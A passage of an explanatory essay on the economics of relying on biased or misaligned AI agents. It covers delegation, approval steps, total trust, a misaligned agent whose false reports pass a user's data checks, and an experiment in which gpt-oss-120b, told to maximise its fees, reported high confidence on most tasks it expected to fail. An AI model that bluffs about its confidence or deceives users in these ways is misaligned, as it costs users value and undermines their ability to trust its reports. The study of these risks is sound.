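The damage can be greater when the agent does not see what the user has found. Moreno de Barreda adds a private signal for the user to the Crawford–Sobel model. The signal moves her choices towards the true state whatever the agent says, so a small exaggeration is less likely to push her much too far, and the agent is more tempted to exaggerate. The intervals it reports can then become less informative. In a wide range of cases, the user's signal does not make up for what the agent stops telling her, and both do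 worse than if she had no signal.

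## Handing the decision to an agent that knows more

In equilibrium, a biased adviser never leaves the user worse off than having no agent, because she can ignore its advice. But many AI agents also act for the user, such as by booking a flight, sending an email or moving money. When the agent chooses the action itself, which economists call delegation, it can leave her worse off than having no agent.

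In the two-state example, action 1 pays the user 2 in state 1 and action 2 pays her 4 in state 2. Suppose the agent receives 5 for a match in state 1 and 1 for a match in state 2. If p is its posterior probability of state 1, it prefers action 1 when 5p > 1 − p, that is, when p > 1/6. With the signal that is right three times in four, its posterior is either 3/4 or 1/4, so it always takes action 1. The user gets ½ × 2 = 1, half her no-agent payoff of 2. As an adviser, the same agent would recommend action 1 every time, so she would ignore its advice and still get 2.

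The user's loss begins abruptly. Suppose the agent values a match in state 1 at r times a match in state 2. As long as r is below 3, the agent follows its signal and the user gets 2.25. Just above 3, it stops following the signal and she gets 1. Her own ratio is ½, so an agent with a ratio of 2.9 has very different priorities from hers, but she loses nothing from the difference. If the agent's ratio is 3.1, she loses more than half her payoff.

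Delegation can also hurt the user when the agent wants exactly what she wants. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) describes an "anti-expert", which gives a probability of 0.8 to whichever of two states is false. Suppose the user thinks the states are equally likely and can bet on either, winning 1 if she is right and losing 1 if she is wrong. If she chooses for herself, her expected winnings are 0. If the anti-expert bets for her, it picks the state it thinks more likely, which is always the false one, so she loses 1 every time. If it only advised her and she knew the pattern, she would win every time by betting against it.

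### When delegation beats advice

Delegation also has an advantage, because an agent that makes the decision itself has no reason to be vague, so its choice reflects everything it knows. In the Crawford–Sobel model, where the user's best amount is the state θ and the agent wants b more, a delegate chooses θ + b. The user's loss is then b² in every state. If she decides without an agent, her expected loss is 1/12, so delegation is worse for her than having no agent once b exceeds √(1/12), or about 0.289.

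Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that the user prefers delegation to advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. With a uniform state and squared losses, this follows from the formula for her expected loss from advice with N intervals, 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3. Informative advice needs at least two intervals, so N² − 1 is at least 3. The second term alone is then at least b², the loss under delegation, so delegation is better.

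| Bias b | Loss from delegation | Loss from the best advice | Loss with no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| 0.27 | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the agent's bias is 0.27, it can tell the user nothing useful, yet she still gains by letting it decide. When the bias exceeds 0.289, delegating leaves her worse off. Her loss from delegating has no upper limit, whereas her loss from relying on advice never exceeds 1/12.

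If the agent sees the state imperfectly, it chooses its best estimate plus b. The user loses b² plus the variance that remains after the agent's observation. Delegation therefore helps the user only if b² is smaller than the reduction in variance from the agent's information. For an agent that can tell only whether the state is above or below 1/2, that reduction is 1/16, so the user should delegate only if b is below 0.25. In this model, better information always makes the agent a better delegate, but it may make the agent a worse adviser.

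Dessein found that keeping a veto to restore the floor usually lowers the user's expected payoff, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. For example, suppose b is 0.2 and she can either accept the agent's proposal or fall back on 1/2. If the agent always proposed θ + 0.2, she could work out θ, and she would reject every proposal between 0.5 and 0.9 because 1/2 would be closer to what she wants. In a state of 0.6, the agent would like 0.8, but she would reject that, so it proposes 0.9, which she accepts. It does the same in every state between 0.5 and 0.7. Once she understands this, she infers from a proposal of 0.9 that the state is about 0.6 on average, and she rejects that proposal too. The veto protects her from the worst outcomes, but it again gives the agent a reason to disguise what it knows.

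All this depends on the agent having a range of amounts to choose from. Sørensen's *Accept or Reject* studies a user who can only say yes or no to a project, and finds that informative advice then leads to the same outcome as delegation. An informative message can only steer her to one of the two actions, so the agent sends whichever message produces the action it prefers. If its recommendations are good enough, she follows them and gets what delegation would have given her. Otherwise she ignores them, and delegation would have left her worse off. Delegation is therefore at best as good for her as advice when she has only two actions and no information of her own.

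### The beliefs on which user and agent disagree

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when delegation is worthwhile in a model with two states and two actions. Xu's agent is human. The motivating case is a child-protection service in Pennsylvania, where an algorithm produces a risk score and a social worker may then make the final decision. The social worker knows things about the family that the algorithm does not, but may investigate too rarely because investigating takes effort. The model assumes only that the agent has private information and known preferences, so an AI agent can take the social worker's place.

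Each party has a cutoff, the belief at which it switches from one action to the other. In the two-state example, the user's cutoff is 2/3 and the agent's is 1/6. Xu calls the range between the cutoffs, where the two want different actions, the disagreement interval. The agent's private signal has two possible readings, each leading to its own posterior belief. Xu proves that delegating leaves the user strictly better off than deciding for herself exactly when one posterior lies below the interval and the other above it.

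To see why, suppose this condition fails. Then the agent either takes the same action after both readings, which the user could have done herself, or switches actions after a reading that would not have changed her mind. If it switches, she would have done better by taking one action whatever the reading.

Delegation can therefore help the user only if the two posteriors are further apart than the interval is long. Here the interval has length 1/2, and the posteriors of 3/4 and 1/4 are exactly 1/2 apart, so delegation cannot help. If the agent's preferences stay the same but its signal is right nine times in ten, the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1, one on each side of the interval. This evidence is strong enough to overcome the agent's preferences, so the agent follows its signal, and the user gets 2.7, as much as if she had seen the signal herself.

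But more knowledge does not always help. Suppose a public forecast has already lowered the probability of state 1 to 0.1. The user and the agent then both favour action 2, and the user expects 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from it. Now suppose the agent makes the decision after receiving a private signal, whose accuracy we can vary.

| Accuracy of the agent's signal | What the agent does | User's payoff from delegation |
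|---|---|---|
| 60% | Always takes action 2 | 3.60 |
| 65% | Follows its signal | 2.47 |
| 75% | Follows its signal | 2.85 |
| 90% | Follows its signal | 3.42 |
| 99% | Follows its signal | 3.76 |

At 60 per cent accuracy, the agent's evidence is too weak to change its choice. At 65 per cent, a reading that points to state 1 raises the probability it assigns to that state to about 0.17, just above its own cutoff of 1/6 but far below the user's cutoff of 2/3. The agent switches to action 1, and the user loses more than a unit on average. Accuracy has to rise to about 95 per cent before delegation is again as good for her as deciding alone.

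Xu shows that this kind of loss arises only when both parties initially agree on the action that the agent is more reluctant to take. A little information can then lead the agent to decide against it. Greater misalignment, meaning a wider disagreement interval, never raises the user's payoff.

### When the option not to delegate protects the user

A user who can decline to delegate avoids the losses in the table. With the forecast at 0.1, she keeps the decision unless the agent's accuracy is above about 95 per cent, and she never gets less than 3.6. Xu proves that a more informative agent never lowers the payoff of a user who has this choice.

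The proof relies on the private signal having only two readings. The result fails when Green's follow-up test adds a third. Delegating to his agent gives the user 2.25 before the test and 2 after it, the same payoffs as following the agent's advice. The option to delegate still guarantees her the payoff she would get without an agent, but not the payoff she had when the agent knew less.

The option to delegate also helps her only if she judges the agent correctly. Xu assumes that she knows both its preferences and its accuracy. If she mistook the agent with payoffs of 5 and 1 for Green's agent, whose payoffs are 4 and 2, she would delegate expecting 2.25 and get 1.

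Information that both the user and the agent see can also hurt the user. Suppose the agent's own signal is right 90 per cent of the time, so that delegation gives her 2.7. Now add a forecast that both of them see and that is right 70 per cent of the time. When the forecast favours state 1, the agent puts the probability of state 1 above 1/6 even if its own signal favours state 2, so it always takes action 1, and she gets 1.4 whether she delegates or not. When the forecast favours state 2, the agent follows its own signal, and she gets 3.06. Her average falls from 2.7 to 2.23, even though she has more information and can still refuse to delegate. For such cases, Xu finds that the best forecast may be as precise as possible about one state and deliberately imprecise about the other.

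A rule that forces delegation removes the user's protection. Xu proves that for some forecasts, delegating is strictly worse than acting on the forecast directly, unless the two cutoffs are the same or one of the agent's readings is conclusive. With a forecast of 0.1 and an agent that is right three times in four, the rule leaves her 0.75 worse off.

Xu's example of such a rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Xu models this as always passing the decision to the human. That is a strong reading of the article, since someone can oversee a system without making each of its decisions. A firm that requires its staff to let an AI agent settle every claim would fit the model better.

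Xu also suggests that misalignment may explain why people assisted by algorithms often do worse than the algorithms alone, as Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found for clinicians choosing antidepressants. The model fits that finding, but so do simpler explanations, such as clinicians misjudging how much to trust the algorithm.

### When the user only approves

Many agents ask for approval before they act, so the user formally keeps the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a boss and a subordinate, who correspond to the user and the agent, face several projects that initially look alike, at least one of which would be very bad for the boss. The boss and the subordinate may each find out what the projects are worth, or may not.

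If the user learns what the options are worth, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent learns this, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. She approves it, because rejecting it would mean choosing blindly or doing nothing. The agent then has real authority, although she has formal authority.

Let E be the probability that the user is informed and e the probability that the agent is. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, her expected payoffs are

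with the final say: EB + (1 − E)eαB

with delegation: eαB + (1 − e)EB

The difference is Ee(1 − α)B. For given E and e, the right to decide benefits the user only when both parties are informed and want different projects. If B is 10, α is 0.7, the agent is informed 90 per cent of the time and the user 10 per cent, she gets 6.67 on average with the final say and 6.40 without it, so an approval step that she can seldom use knowledgeably adds only 0.27.

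Approving unread proposals makes sense in this model because the agent's favourite is good for the user on average. But if she did the same with the agent whose payoffs are 5 and 1, she would get 1, just as if she had delegated. Having the final say protects her only if she is prepared to refuse. Aghion and Tirole observe that a boss with too many matters to supervise loses effective control and approves many projects that are not the best for her. Someone who supervises a dozen agents at once is in much the same position.

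In their model, the subordinate puts less effort into finding good projects when the boss is more likely to overrule him, so more checking has a drawback. Delegation raises that effort, which can make up for the boss's loss of control. For an AI agent, the argument applies only if training has made it search more thoroughly when users are more likely to accept its proposals.

### Trusting an agent with every decision

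So far the user has handed over one known decision. With a general-purpose assistant, she gives access to her accounts before she knows what decisions will come up. Dorst and colleagues ask when someone should be willing to give another party power of attorney over any decision. They prove that she should be willing exactly when her beliefs meet a condition they call total trust. For any quantity and any threshold t, if she learns that the agent's estimate of the quantity is at least t, her own estimate must then be at least t.

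*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents. In its two-state example, the user thinks states a and b are equally likely, and the choice is again between two bets that win or lose 1. If she chooses alone, her expected payoff is 0. The agent shares her goals and assigns state a probability 0.8 when a holds and 0.1 when b holds. It therefore picks the right bet in both states, so delegating gives her 1.

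Delegating to this agent never leaves the user worse off, whatever the stakes, because in both states the agent's probabilities are closer to the truth than hers. Suppose betting on a is worthwhile only if its probability exceeds some cutoff, which depends on the stakes. With a cutoff between 0.1 and 0.8, the agent always bets correctly. With a higher cutoff it always bets on b, and with a lower one always on a, but the user would have made the same bets at her own probability of 0.5.

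Another example from Herrmann and colleagues helps to show how much the phrase "every decision" matters. A user will face a bet on whether it rains, and she thinks rain is as likely as not. Her agent again shares her goals but is badly underconfident. Rain is certain when it forecasts 60 per cent and impossible when it forecasts 40 per cent. She should still let it decide, whatever the price of the bet. If a bet that pays a dollar when it rains costs between 40 and 60 cents, the agent always makes the right choice. At other prices, it does what she would have done anyway.

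The list could also include a bet that costs 90 cents and returns a dollar if it rains, but stands only if the agent's forecast is 60 per cent. The user would accept it without knowing the forecast, since she wins 10 cents whenever the bet stands. The agent declines it because, by its own forecast, a 60 per cent chance of rain is too low for the price. Delegating therefore loses her an expected 5 cents. "Every decision" includes this bet, even though no ordinary bookmaker would offer it.

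The theorem on misaligned agents by Herrmann and colleagues uses the same device. It assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and preferences, and that the possible problems include bets that depend on them. Under these assumptions, the user should delegate every problem only if learning the agent's beliefs and preferences would lead her to share its preferences between actions. If they would still disagree about even one pair of actions, there is a problem in which only that disagreement matters.

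Suppose the agent with payoffs of 5 and 1 has the 90 per cent signal and still weights the user's payoffs at two and a half times their value in state 1 and a quarter of their value in state 2. At stakes of 2 and 4, delegation gives her 2.7, compared with 2 without the agent. If the stakes vary but each action still has a payoff only when it matches the state, delegation never lowers her payoff by more than a tenth of what she would get without the agent.

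In a modified version of the problem, the user gets nothing from either action when the agent's signal points to state 1, and gets 2 for matching the state when the signal points to state 2. Alone, she takes action 2 and expects ½ × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9. When the signal points to state 2, the agent expects 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from action 1 and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from action 2, so it takes action 1. Her expected payoff is then ½ × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, a ninth of what she expects without the agent.

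Near-perfect alignment is therefore needed largely because of problems built around the agent's particular beliefs. A user who delegates one kind of task may never face such a problem. The post *Local Trust* gives a similar case, in which a person is better off letting an overconfident forecaster decide on one question, whatever the stakes, even though that person would not adopt her probabilities. An assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account faces a much wider range of problems, and a counterparty who has studied its behavior could deliberately construct a damaging one.

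For more limited delegation, Herrmann and colleagues say the user should delegate if she expects to do better, on average, over the problems the agent would meet than over those she would meet herself. The problems may differ because the agent may have options she lacks. In one of their examples, a user can reach three boxes with uncertain contents, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average, and may leave any box closed. An agent with the same beliefs and goals can reach two more, worth 2.5 and 5. If each party is equally likely to meet any box within reach, she averages 0.67 alone and 1.9 through the agent. She would still gain from delegating if the agent kept 1 for itself each time. Wider reach can also hurt her if it gives a misaligned agent access to choices with much worse outcomes.

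A user who is unsure about an agent's accuracy or preferences can sometimes find out by trying the agent. Herrmann and colleagues model this as a repeated choice between delegating and deciding alone, and in their preliminary simulations a standard learning algorithm settled on the better of the two. They note that this works less well as the stakes rise, because each trial is a real decision whose consequences the user bears.

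## When the user cannot tell whose interests the agent serves

In the cases discussed so far, the user has usually known what the agent wants and could work out from this how it decides what to report. A user of a commercial AI system may know neither. Even if most such systems serve their users well, the user cannot tell from a single report whether this one does.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a user who has to decide which patients should get a risky treatment, such as an operation for an irregular heartbeat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1 to her, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. She knows from past data that 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. Treating everyone would give her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so without an agent she treats nobody and gets 0.

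She now gives an agent access to one more attribute of the patients, which 40 per cent of them have. The agent knows how the attribute relates to need, but she does not. It reports the share of patients who need treatment among those with the attribute and among those without it, and she treats a group if its reported share is at least one half. An aligned agent reports the true shares, while a misaligned agent tries to make her payoff as low as possible.

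Suppose the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment. An aligned agent reports this, so she treats them and gets 0.4, her full-information payoff. A misaligned agent reports that nobody with the attribute needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. She then treats the 60 per cent of patients who lack the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6.

Checking the report against her own data does not expose the lie, because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, the overall rate she already knows.

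The lie does so much damage because the attribute is so informative. The attribute that would help her most with an aligned agent also exposes her to the largest loss with a misaligned one. If the attribute had nothing to do with need, the same lie would lead her to treat a random 60 per cent of patients, for a payoff of 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.12.

Good's theorem does not apply to this user, because she acts on the report as if it were true. If she knew how common misaligned agents were and how each kind of agent reported, she could discount the report accordingly, and her expected payoff would be at least as high as without an agent.

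### Limiting how many patients the agent can affect

The user cannot choose whether her agent is aligned, but she can choose how rare an attribute to show it. If only 10 per cent of patients have the attribute, an aligned agent can at best point her to 10 per cent who all need treatment, which gives her 0.1. A misaligned agent can at worst recommend treating 10 per cent who don't need it, which gives her −0.1. It can't persuade her to treat the other 90 per cent, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 45 per cent of all patients, and she knows that only 40 per cent need it.

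This protection ends when the attribute covers 20 per cent of patients. Half of the remaining 80 per cent is exactly 40 per cent of all patients, so a misaligned agent can then recommend treating the larger group without contradicting her data.

| Patients with the attribute | Best case, with an aligned agent | Worst case, with a misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (no information) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
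| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 |

Fudenberg and Liang call the best available combinations of these two payoffs the efficient frontier. Up to 20 per cent, each gain in the best case comes with an equal loss in the worst case. Beyond that, each gain comes with a loss twice as large. The 30 per cent attribute is not on the frontier, because the user could toss a coin between the attributes of just under 20 and 40 per cent. On average, she would still gain 0.3 in the best case but would lose only 0.4 in the worst.

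Her best choice depends on the probability m that the agent is misaligned. If she expects the best case from an aligned agent and the worst case from a misaligned one, the 40 per cent attribute gives her 0.4(1 − m) − 0.6m = 0.4 − m, and the attribute of just under 20 per cent gives her 0.2 − 0.4m. The 40 per cent attribute is better when m is below 1/3, and the smaller one is better when m is between 1/3 and 1/2. When m is above 1/2, she should give the agent no information.

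A user who knows m therefore never expects less than her no-agent payoff. But if she thinks m is 0.2 when it is 0.6, she will choose the 40 per cent attribute, expecting a payoff of 0.2 but getting −0.2.

The cutoff is 1/2 because the stakes are equal. If an unneeded treatment left her worse off by 3 instead of 1, even a very rare attribute would be worth using only when m was below 1/4.

Some users also have past data on several groups of patients, and can restrict the agent more in some groups than in others. In an example from Fudenberg and Liang, 65 per cent of one group need treatment and 52 per cent of another. With an unrestricted agent, the user's payoff in the 65 per cent group ranges from −0.35 to 0.65. If she uses an attribute that singles out only 30 per cent of that group, the range becomes 0 to 0.60, so the worst case improves by 0.35 while the best case falls by only 0.05.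 In the 52 per cent group, the unrestricted range is −0.48 to 0.52, and she can raise the worst case to 0 only by cutting the best case to 0.08. As her distrust grows, she should therefore restrict the agent first in groups where her own data clearly favour one decision.

A limit on the number of treatments is a simpler safeguard. The April version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) lets the user set a treatment rate for each group. If she sets the rate at exactly 40 per cent in the original example, a misaligned agent can still pick the wrong patients, but her worst payoff rises from −0.6 to −0.4. The trade-off is then one-for-one along the whole frontier. The June version finds that a user should first delegate decisions about people whose outcomes are most uncertain, then include people with more certain outcomes as she accepts more risk.

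She can do even better if she knows in advance how much an attribute could reveal. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment and the agent is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. Without such knowledge, she can't expect to gain anything. But suppose she can find an attribute that might prove a patient needs treatment and could never come close to ruling it out. In the best design, about 16 per cent of patients have the attribute, and she knows that at least 16 per cent of any group the agent recommends need treatment. An aligned agent then gives her a payoff of up to 0.16, while a misaligned one can't reduce her payoff below −0.11. By the 2025 paper's formula, such attributes are worth using until the probability of misalignment reaches 71 per cent. But she has to learn these limits from a source other than the agent.

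### What a less hostile agent would change

In this model, the misaligned agent's interests are exactly opposed to the user's. This assumption is useful for finding the worst case, but an agent that earns commissions or tries to keep people using it has no reason to want the user to fail. Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment for later work.

In the 40 per cent example, the effect of a milder conflict depends on its direction. An agent that earns a commission on every treatment wants the user to treat as many patients as possible, so it always reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment. If the patients who need treatment are all in the smaller group, she gets −0.6, the same as with the hostile agent. If two thirds of the larger group do need treatment, the report is true and she gets 0.2. An agent that wants as few treatments as possible can report that 40 per cent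 of each group need treatment. She then treats nobody and gets 0, which misses a possible gain but leaves her no worse off than without an agent. A commercial bias is therefore less harmful on average than hostility, but its worst case can be just as bad.

A biased agent is much less dangerous when the user knows its reporting rule. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model a user who guesses a series of yes-or-no facts and an agent that wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. The agent sees all the facts and commits to a reporting rule that she knows. She can't do worse than she would from her prior beliefs alone, but under any rule that is best for the agent, she gets at most 1.5 times as much. In an example with six facts, of the rules that are best for the agent, the one that is best for her gives her about 1.26 times what she would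 get from her prior beliefs.

### An agent that sells its own services

The Confidence Game of Arghal and colleagues also involves a milder conflict of interest. The agent earns a fee whenever the user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds, and only the agent knows how likely it is to succeed.

In the version tested, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can always complete it herself, but the effort reduces her payoff by 0.5, leaving her with 0.5 per task. The agent's fee is 0.1. On an easy task the agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time, so delegating gives her 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75. On a hard task it succeeds 15 per cent of the time, so delegating gives her 0.05. She should delegate when the agent's chance of success is above 60 per cent.

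There are two rounds. In each, the agent learns whether the task is easy or hard and reports high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeds. If she does the task herself, she learns nothing about how the agent would have done. She carries her updated beliefs about the agent from the first round into the second.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. An honest agent always reports its confidence truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80 per cent of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20 per cent easy.

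In the last round, a strategic agent has no future business to protect, so if the user delegates only after a high report, it reports high confidence on every task. The user then has to judge whether a high report comes from an easy task or a bluff. Given the payoffs, she should delegate only if an easy task is at least 1.8 times as likely as a bluff.

If half of all agents are honest and, independently, half are able, half of all tasks are easy and a quarter lead to a bluff. The ratio of easy tasks to bluffs is 2, so the user delegates after a high report. Arghal and colleagues call this conditional trust. If only 30 per cent of agents are honest, 35 per cent of tasks lead to a bluff, the ratio falls to about 1.4 and she never delegates. In this region of distrust, even honest agents are useless to her, because she cannot tell them from dishonest ones. In a third region, blind trust, she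 thinks the agent so able that she may delegate whatever it reports.

### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which a strategic agent reports honestly in the first round to protect its reputation. If the user expected every agent to report honestly, she would assume that every high report came from an easy task. Even easy tasks fail 15 per cent of the time, so she would attribute any failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could then bluff on hard tasks and collect the fee without harming its reputation.

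Once the user expects some bluffing, a failure does count against the agent, but she sees failures only on tasks she delegates. An agent that reports low confidence on a hard task loses the fee but avoids an 85 per cent chance that she will see it fail.

Suppose half of agents are honest, half are able, and every strategic agent bluffs. If an agent gives a high report and then fails, the probability that it is honest falls from 50 to 13 per cent, and the user won't delegate in the last round. If it gives a high report and then succeeds, she keeps using it, because the probability that it is able rises to 75 per cent while the probability that it is honest falls only slightly, to 46 per cent.

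A strategic agent facing a hard task therefore weighs a guaranteed fee now against an 85 per cent risk of losing the next one. If the current fee matters to it more than 0.85 times as much as the next, it always bluffs. If the current fee matters less than that, it bluffs on only some hard tasks. It cannot stop altogether, because the user would then go back to treating failures as bad luck.

A strong reputation removes even this restraint. If the user thinks the agent is 90 per cent likely to be honest and 90 per cent likely to be able, she will still think it 75 per cent likely to be honest after one failure. She will delegate to it again, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the future.

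### What a language model did in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, in the agent's role. Each prompt gave the rules and payoffs, the user's current beliefs and the model's true chance of success, either 85 or 15 per cent. It also described the model as a strategic, able agent and told it to maximize its own payoff over two rounds. Before choosing a report, the model had to state what it expected to earn in each round from each choice. They repeated this about 4,000 times, across 25 combinations of beliefs and four weights on the first round.

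The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks, even though the prompt had just told it that it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 98 per cent of the easy tasks, so nearly all the false reports overstated its chance of success. Poor self-knowledge can't explain them, because the prompt indicated how likely the model was to succeed.

The model still bluffed less than the theory predicts. In cases where a strategic agent should always have bluffed, it did so 72 per cent of the time. Its stated expectations help to explain the difference, because when the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at only 68 per cent on average. It also acted as if one failure could lose it the user's trust, even when its reputation was secure. A model that predicted users better might bluff more.

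The prompt made the model's own payoff the goal, so the experiment measures how the model behaves under that incentive, not how often an ordinary assistant bluffs. The rate of bluffing ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five wordings of the prompt, and the main results use the wording that produced the least bluffing.

In a further test, the model had to estimate its own chance of success. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, some of them several times, both when simply asked for its confidence and when acting as a strategic agent in the game.

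| | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82% | 86% |
| Correct answers | 73% | 67% |
| Gap in confidence between right and wrong answers | 29 points | 14 points |
| Correct answers when stated confidence was at least 90% | 87% | 74% |

The model was already overconfident, and the game doubled the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Part of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. But the reports also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the game, more than half of the reports expressed complete certainty.

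### What the false reports cost the user

To work out how much a user would lose from this behaviour, Arghal and colleagues used the measured rate of bluffing but calculated the user's behaviour. They again express her loss as a share of what an honest agent would add to the payoff she would get without an agent.

A single last-round task shows how the measure works. Half of agents are able, and every strategic agent always reports high confidence.

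| User's expected payoff | Half of agents honest | 30% of agents honest |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| If every agent reported honestly | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| She takes reports at face value | 0.513 | 0.468 |
| She knows the reporting rule | 0.513 | 0.500 |

An honest agent would raise the user's payoff by 0.125. When half of agents are honest, bluffing removes 90 per cent of that gain. Knowing the rule doesn't help her, because delegating after a high report is already her best choice. The reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones, and she can't recover the missing information.

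When only 30 per cent of agents are honest, a user who takes reports at face value loses 126 per cent of the gain an honest agent would have provided, so she ends up worse off than with no agent. If she knew the rule, she would stop delegating and get her no-agent payoff of 0.5, which would limit her loss to 100 per cent of that gain.

The same calculation over two rounds, using the model's measured reports in the first, gives the average loss of 68 per cent mentioned earlier for a user who takes reports at face value. Of that loss, 71 per cent would remain even if she knew the rule. The other 29 per cent comes from believing reports she should have discounted. The share she cannot recover grows with her trust, from 59 per cent when she thinks one agent in ten is honest to 95 per cent when she thinks nine in ten are.

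The loss reaches 562 per cent when every agent is strategic and has low ability. Over two tasks, the user would get 1.00 by doing the work herself and 1.10 from an honest agent of low ability. With the strategic agent she gets about 0.54. That is 0.56 less than the honest agent would have given her, and the honest agent would have added only 0.10 to what she could get alone. The percentage is so large partly because an honest agent of low ability adds little, but the fall from 1.00 to 0.54 is still severe.

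If all the strategic agents are able, the user gets about 1.26. An honest agent would get her 1.40, so she loses 36 per cent of the possible gain, but she still gets well above 1.00. Ability can therefore make a dishonest agent worth using. The break-even share of able agents is about 64 per cent.

These figures rest on three assumptions: the user keeps believing high reports even after she has seen the agent fail, the model always bluffs in the second round (its reports were measured only in the first), and less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When told that it had low ability, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often, which reduced a similar loss from 576 to 537 per cent.

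A user who knows the reporting rule can still choose badly if she misjudges how many agents are able. When more than 73 per cent of strategic agents are able, a user with this mistaken belief does worse on average than one who takes reports at face value, because she turns down too many agents that she would have gained from using.

### When an aligned agent also protects its reputation

The honest agents in the Confidence Game tell the truth regardless of the consequences for themselves. Economists have also studied advisers who share the user's goals but choose their reports with their reputation in mind. This research applies to an AI agent if its training makes its reports depend on whether users will trust it later.

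Concern for its reputation can make a misaligned agent useful for a while. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how an adviser whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then gains by exploiting that credibility. A good record is therefore weak evidence of alignment if a misaligned agent would have built the same one. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2019) finds a related drawback of truthful reporting. If concern for reputation makes both biased and unbiased experts tell the truth, the user makes better decisions now but learns only about the experts' ability, because she doesn't see the false reports that would have shown her which of them were biased.

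An aligned agent may also lie to avoid looking biased. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models a user who asks the same adviser about two decisions. The adviser sees an imperfect signal of whether a high or low amount is best. A good adviser shares the user's goals, and a bad one always wants a higher amount. For example, an investment adviser may want to help a client or to sell surplus stock.

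Suppose the user thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser sees a signal that is right three times in four. A good adviser reports it truthfully, while a bad one always says "high". If the adviser says "high" and turns out to be right, the probability that it is good still falls from 50 to 43 per cent, because bad advisers say "high" more often. If it says "low", the user knows that it is good. A good adviser that sees a high signal therefore has a reason to say "low", so that the user will believe its later advice.

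Morris shows that if the later decision matters enough, the first report carries no information. The user then does only as well on the first decision as she would without an agent, even if her adviser is perfectly aligned. When reputation matters less, it can help her by making a bad adviser more truthful and by revealing which kind of adviser she has.

If the bad adviser instead wants the opposite of what the user wants, as in *Friend or Foe*, there is always an equilibrium in which the good adviser is truthful. A hostile adviser does not favour any one report, so telling the truth does not make a good adviser look bad. In this respect, suspicion of a commercial bias can damage good advice more than suspicion of hostility.

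The user's freedom to walk away can make matters worse. Ely and Välimäki (2003), in *Bad Reputation*, model a case where an adviser's desire to look good destroys all the value of the relationship. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, retell it with a mechanic who can tell whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Customers see which repairs the mechanic has made, but not whether the cars needed them. They fear a bad mechanic who replaces every engine.

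A good mechanic may by chance get several cars in a row that need new engines. One more replacement would drive customers away, so the mechanic is tempted to do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine. Customers foresee this and stay away earlier, which makes the temptation arise earlier too. In the end, a mechanic who cares enough about the future gets almost no business. Once customers stop coming, the mechanic cannot produce the evidence that would restore their trust.

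The customers end up with the same payoff as if there were no mechanic. If they knew the mechanic was good, there would be an equilibrium in which he always made the right repair and they all came in. Ely and colleagues show that the result can survive even if customers also learn how the repairs turned out, as long as that information is imperfect. It fails if customers think it likely enough that the mechanic would make the right repair regardless of reputation. Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can also avoid the loss if the customers, like the mechanic, care about the long run.

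## When other people react to the user's informed agent

A competent, honest agent that wants only what the user wants can still leave her worse off than she would be without it. This can happen when somebody else knows she has the agent and acts differently because of it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody else reacts.

Mattsson and colleagues work through two such cases. In one, the agent informs the user privately, and in the other, it can prove a fact about her in public. In both, her opponent knows that the agent exists and what it can observe, and expects it to help her.

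### A private message that lowers the user's payoff

In the private case there are two equally likely states, A and B. The user can guess the state or decline to guess. At the same time, her opponent chooses between two moves, L and R. Each cell lists her payoff first, then his.

| | She declines | She guesses right | She guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| He chooses L | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | −10, 0 |
| He chooses R | 3, 1 | 4, 0 | −10, 0 |

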